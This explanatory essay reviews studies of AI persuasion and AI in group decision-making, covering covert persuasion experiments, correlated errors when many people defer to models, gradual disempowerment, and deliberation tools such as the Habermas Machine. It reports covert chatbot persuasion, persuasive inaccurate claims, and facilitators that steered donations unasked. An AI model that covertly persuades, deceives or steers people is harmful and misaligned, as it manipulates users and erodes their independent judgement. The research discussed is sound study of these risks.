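Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. People rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Talking to the AI systems moved people's ratings about 14 points more than chatting about something unpolitical did. The AI systems' effect was 4.6 points larger than that of debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, and 5.9 points larger than that of professional canvassers.

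The AI's advantage seems to come from saying more. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it for eight hours. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well. Listeners mostly could not tell which persuaders had made things up.

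The conversations also affected donations. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than those who had chatted about something else, and those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more. But among participants the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

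The participants in these experiments had agreed to listen to an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built assistant. For eight weeks, some participants had an assistant that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an unmodified assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

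Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth the size of the open one.

The covert assistant had few opportunities to argue about basic income. It mentioned the policy in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Users who did see one changed their views only slightly, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users of the covert assistant also found it more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

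In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the large persuasive effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world, and the experiment by Velez and colleagues helps explain why. The experiment is less reassuring about the values people apply in their private lives. Hardly anyone asks chatbots about basic income, but many people ask about their partners, parents and jobs, and get long answers on those subjects. A chatbot that had learned in training to favour cutting off difficult relatives, for example, would give that advice whenever someone asked about one.

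People may also resist an AI less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote all the replies but some participants believed they were talking to a human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. When people argue back in a public debate, their objections also help everyone else who is listening.

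One way to choose between old and new values would be to look at how people changed. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A council could accept residents' new view of evening buses if the system had persuaded them with true figures about cost. This rule seems sensible, but residents could not apply it alone if, like the listeners in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, they couldn't tell true claims from false. Developers can help by telling systems to give only accurate information. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI systems could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it, but that this instruction greatly reduced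 their power to mislead.

### When many people follow one source

Relying on one source can make a group's decisions worse even if the advice is honest and better than most people's own judgement. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, explains a result that the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. If each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows.

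Take 101 people who are each right 70 percent of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least 51 of them make the same mistake at once, so it is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If all 101 follow a machine that is right 90 percent of the time, each person is right more often than before, but the group is right only 90 percent of the time. Most of the damage happens long before everyone defers:

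| People who follow the machine | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 99.9% |
| 20 | 99.3% |
| 30 | 94% |
| 40 | 90% |
| 101 | 90% |

Once 40 of the 101 people follow the machine, the other 61 can rarely outvote it when it is wrong. Yet each person who starts to defer raises their own accuracy from 70 to 90 percent, so nobody has a private reason to stop. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan found a similar conflict in 2021, in which a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

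Real groups fall far short of independence, though. People read the same news, speak the same language and hear the same misleading witness, so they tend to make the same mistakes. As Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, a set of sources with related errors is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If every pair of people has errors with correlation r, the usual formula for averaging n estimates gives this smaller number:

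n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. At 0.1, 101 people are equivalent to about 9 independent ones, and at 0.3 to about 3. If each person is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 90 percent of the time in a group of 9 independent people and 78 percent in a group of 3. A real group of 101 might therefore do no better than the machine, and possibly worse. This estimate is rough, because the formula is for averages, not votes, and the correlations come from forecasting, not moral judgement. But the figure of 99.9 percent clearly exaggerates what most groups would lose by deferring.

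Asking several chatbots restores little of the lost independence. Spiro gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of a single model were equivalent to about 1.4. The models Spiro tested are now old. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) also argues that such figures depend on how independence is defined. Two models that both fail the hardest questions will seem to agree more than independent models would, even if nothing else connects them.

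Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors, using predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. After allowing for everyone learning more about the right answer, Spiro found no detectable shift towards the models' mistakes. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, and people who forecast as a hobby are probably less likely than most to copy a chatbot.

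### Decisions that citizens cannot take part in

Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer. The question of whether a town should pay for evening buses may have no correct answer apart from what its residents decide after talking it over. People can object to letting a machine decide such a question even if they don't doubt its accuracy.

The philosopher John Danaher made a well-known version of this objection in 2016, under the name "algocracy", or rule by algorithms. He argued that a public decision is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in the process and understand the grounds for the result. A complicated algorithm can prevent both, even when it makes good decisions. For example, a resident who asks why the last bus now leaves at six might be told that the timetable maximises predicted satisfaction. Even if that is true, it doesn't give the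 resident any reasoning they could challenge.

Defenders of algorithms can fairly answer that few citizens understand how a central bank sets interest rates. But a parliament can make bankers explain themselves, and voters can replace a government that appoints bad ones. Danaher's objection is strongest where nobody, including the officials in charge, can follow the system's reasoning. It is much weaker against software that applies published rules citizens helped write.

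A government might also fix today's values in place. Citizens change their minds about what is fair partly because small minorities argue for new views. If most people took their moral views from systems trained on what the majority believed last year, those minorities might find it harder to get a hearing. Systems built around what people would think on reflection might avoid this, but only if their designers had chosen the right account of reflection. Elections at least let people reverse a choice of values they regret.

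Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think the danger goes beyond any one decision. They argue that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people's interests because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot work without people. Wages make up around 60 percent of American economic output, for example, so businesses need workers, and workers have money to spend on what they want. A government that depends on taxes from citizens' work has a reason to keep those citizens healthy, educated and fairly content.

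If AI does most of the work, people lose some of the influence that comes from being needed. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less need of its citizens' goodwill. Companies could use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which would bring them more wealth. Any firm or country that kept people in charge would lose ground to competitors if doing so slowed it down. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could eventually lose all meaningful influence even if no AI system seizes power and each system does what its designers intend. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

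This is an argument about incentives, and much of it depends on forecasts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI and a steady loss of human influence. The steady loss is the doubtful part, because people who can still vote could tax AI profits, pay themselves an income or keep certain jobs for humans. Whether they would do so in time depends partly on whether they can still form and defend a view of their own interests. If that view came mostly from AI companies' products, voting would protect them less than it appears to.

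### AI that helps groups deliberate

AI can also help people reach decisions together. The best-known system for this is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of public debate. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts statements that might express common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the ones the group sees. Members vote, criticise the winning statement, and receive new statements revised in response.

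The original experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time, and groups ended up less divided than they began. The first statements gave majority and minority opinions roughly proportionate weight, and the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more.

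Critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports one critic's point that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. A model trained to predict endorsement may also favour inoffensive statements over definite ones, much as a preference model can favour flattery. Tessler and colleagues accept that such a system is opaque, which can undermine its legitimacy. But the voting rule in their design is explicit, so a town could choose one that protects minorities, and everyone could see that it had done so.

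In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real donations among charities after five-minute discussions. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points, although nobody had asked them to favour any charity. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mostly because it felt more inclusive, but the transcripts showed that people did not take part more equally. Participants also trusted the process more in the same conditions in which the AI had steered the outcome, so a council that judged a facilitator by participants' satisfaction would have missed the steering.

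An AI that only asked questions improved group discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss policies such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than those of people who had watched an unrelated video, and 0.27 higher than those of people who had answered similar questions alone in writing. The gain came mainly from groups with real disagreement.

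The language model that had asked the questions also did the scoring, although the researchers checked it against a second model and a sample of human judgements. People who had talked to the chatbot tended to change their opinions during that conversation, while the others changed theirs during the group discussion. The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral, but it moved some changes of opinion from a public conversation to a private one.

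These systems still need people to read, write and come back, which limits how many will take part. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would include a whole city in a debate that few residents have time for. But residents would no longer hear objections and reconsider their views, so the representatives would rely on opinions that residents might have changed during the debate.

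Citizens can also help write the rules that an AI system follows. Tessler and colleagues recount how the United States changed its algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. The existing rules counted time on the waiting list and the extra years of life a patient could expect, and some people objected that this was unfair to older patients. After 20 years and many rounds of public consultation, experts, patients and their advocates settled on a formula with ten factors, which doctors and patient groups widely praised.

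In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles. The organisers still had to decide whom to invite and how to turn thousands of votes into a usable text, but the public could see both the votes and the text.

Consulting people once is not enough if the system then changes what they want. The council in the bus example could record residents' views before the system starts work, and give some randomly chosen neighbourhoods an information service that never discusses how to spend an evening. Comparing the neighbourhoods a year later would show how far the system's conversations had shifted people's tastes. Residents would still have to decide whether to accept the shift, and they could do that better at a public meeting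 where they could see both sets of answers.
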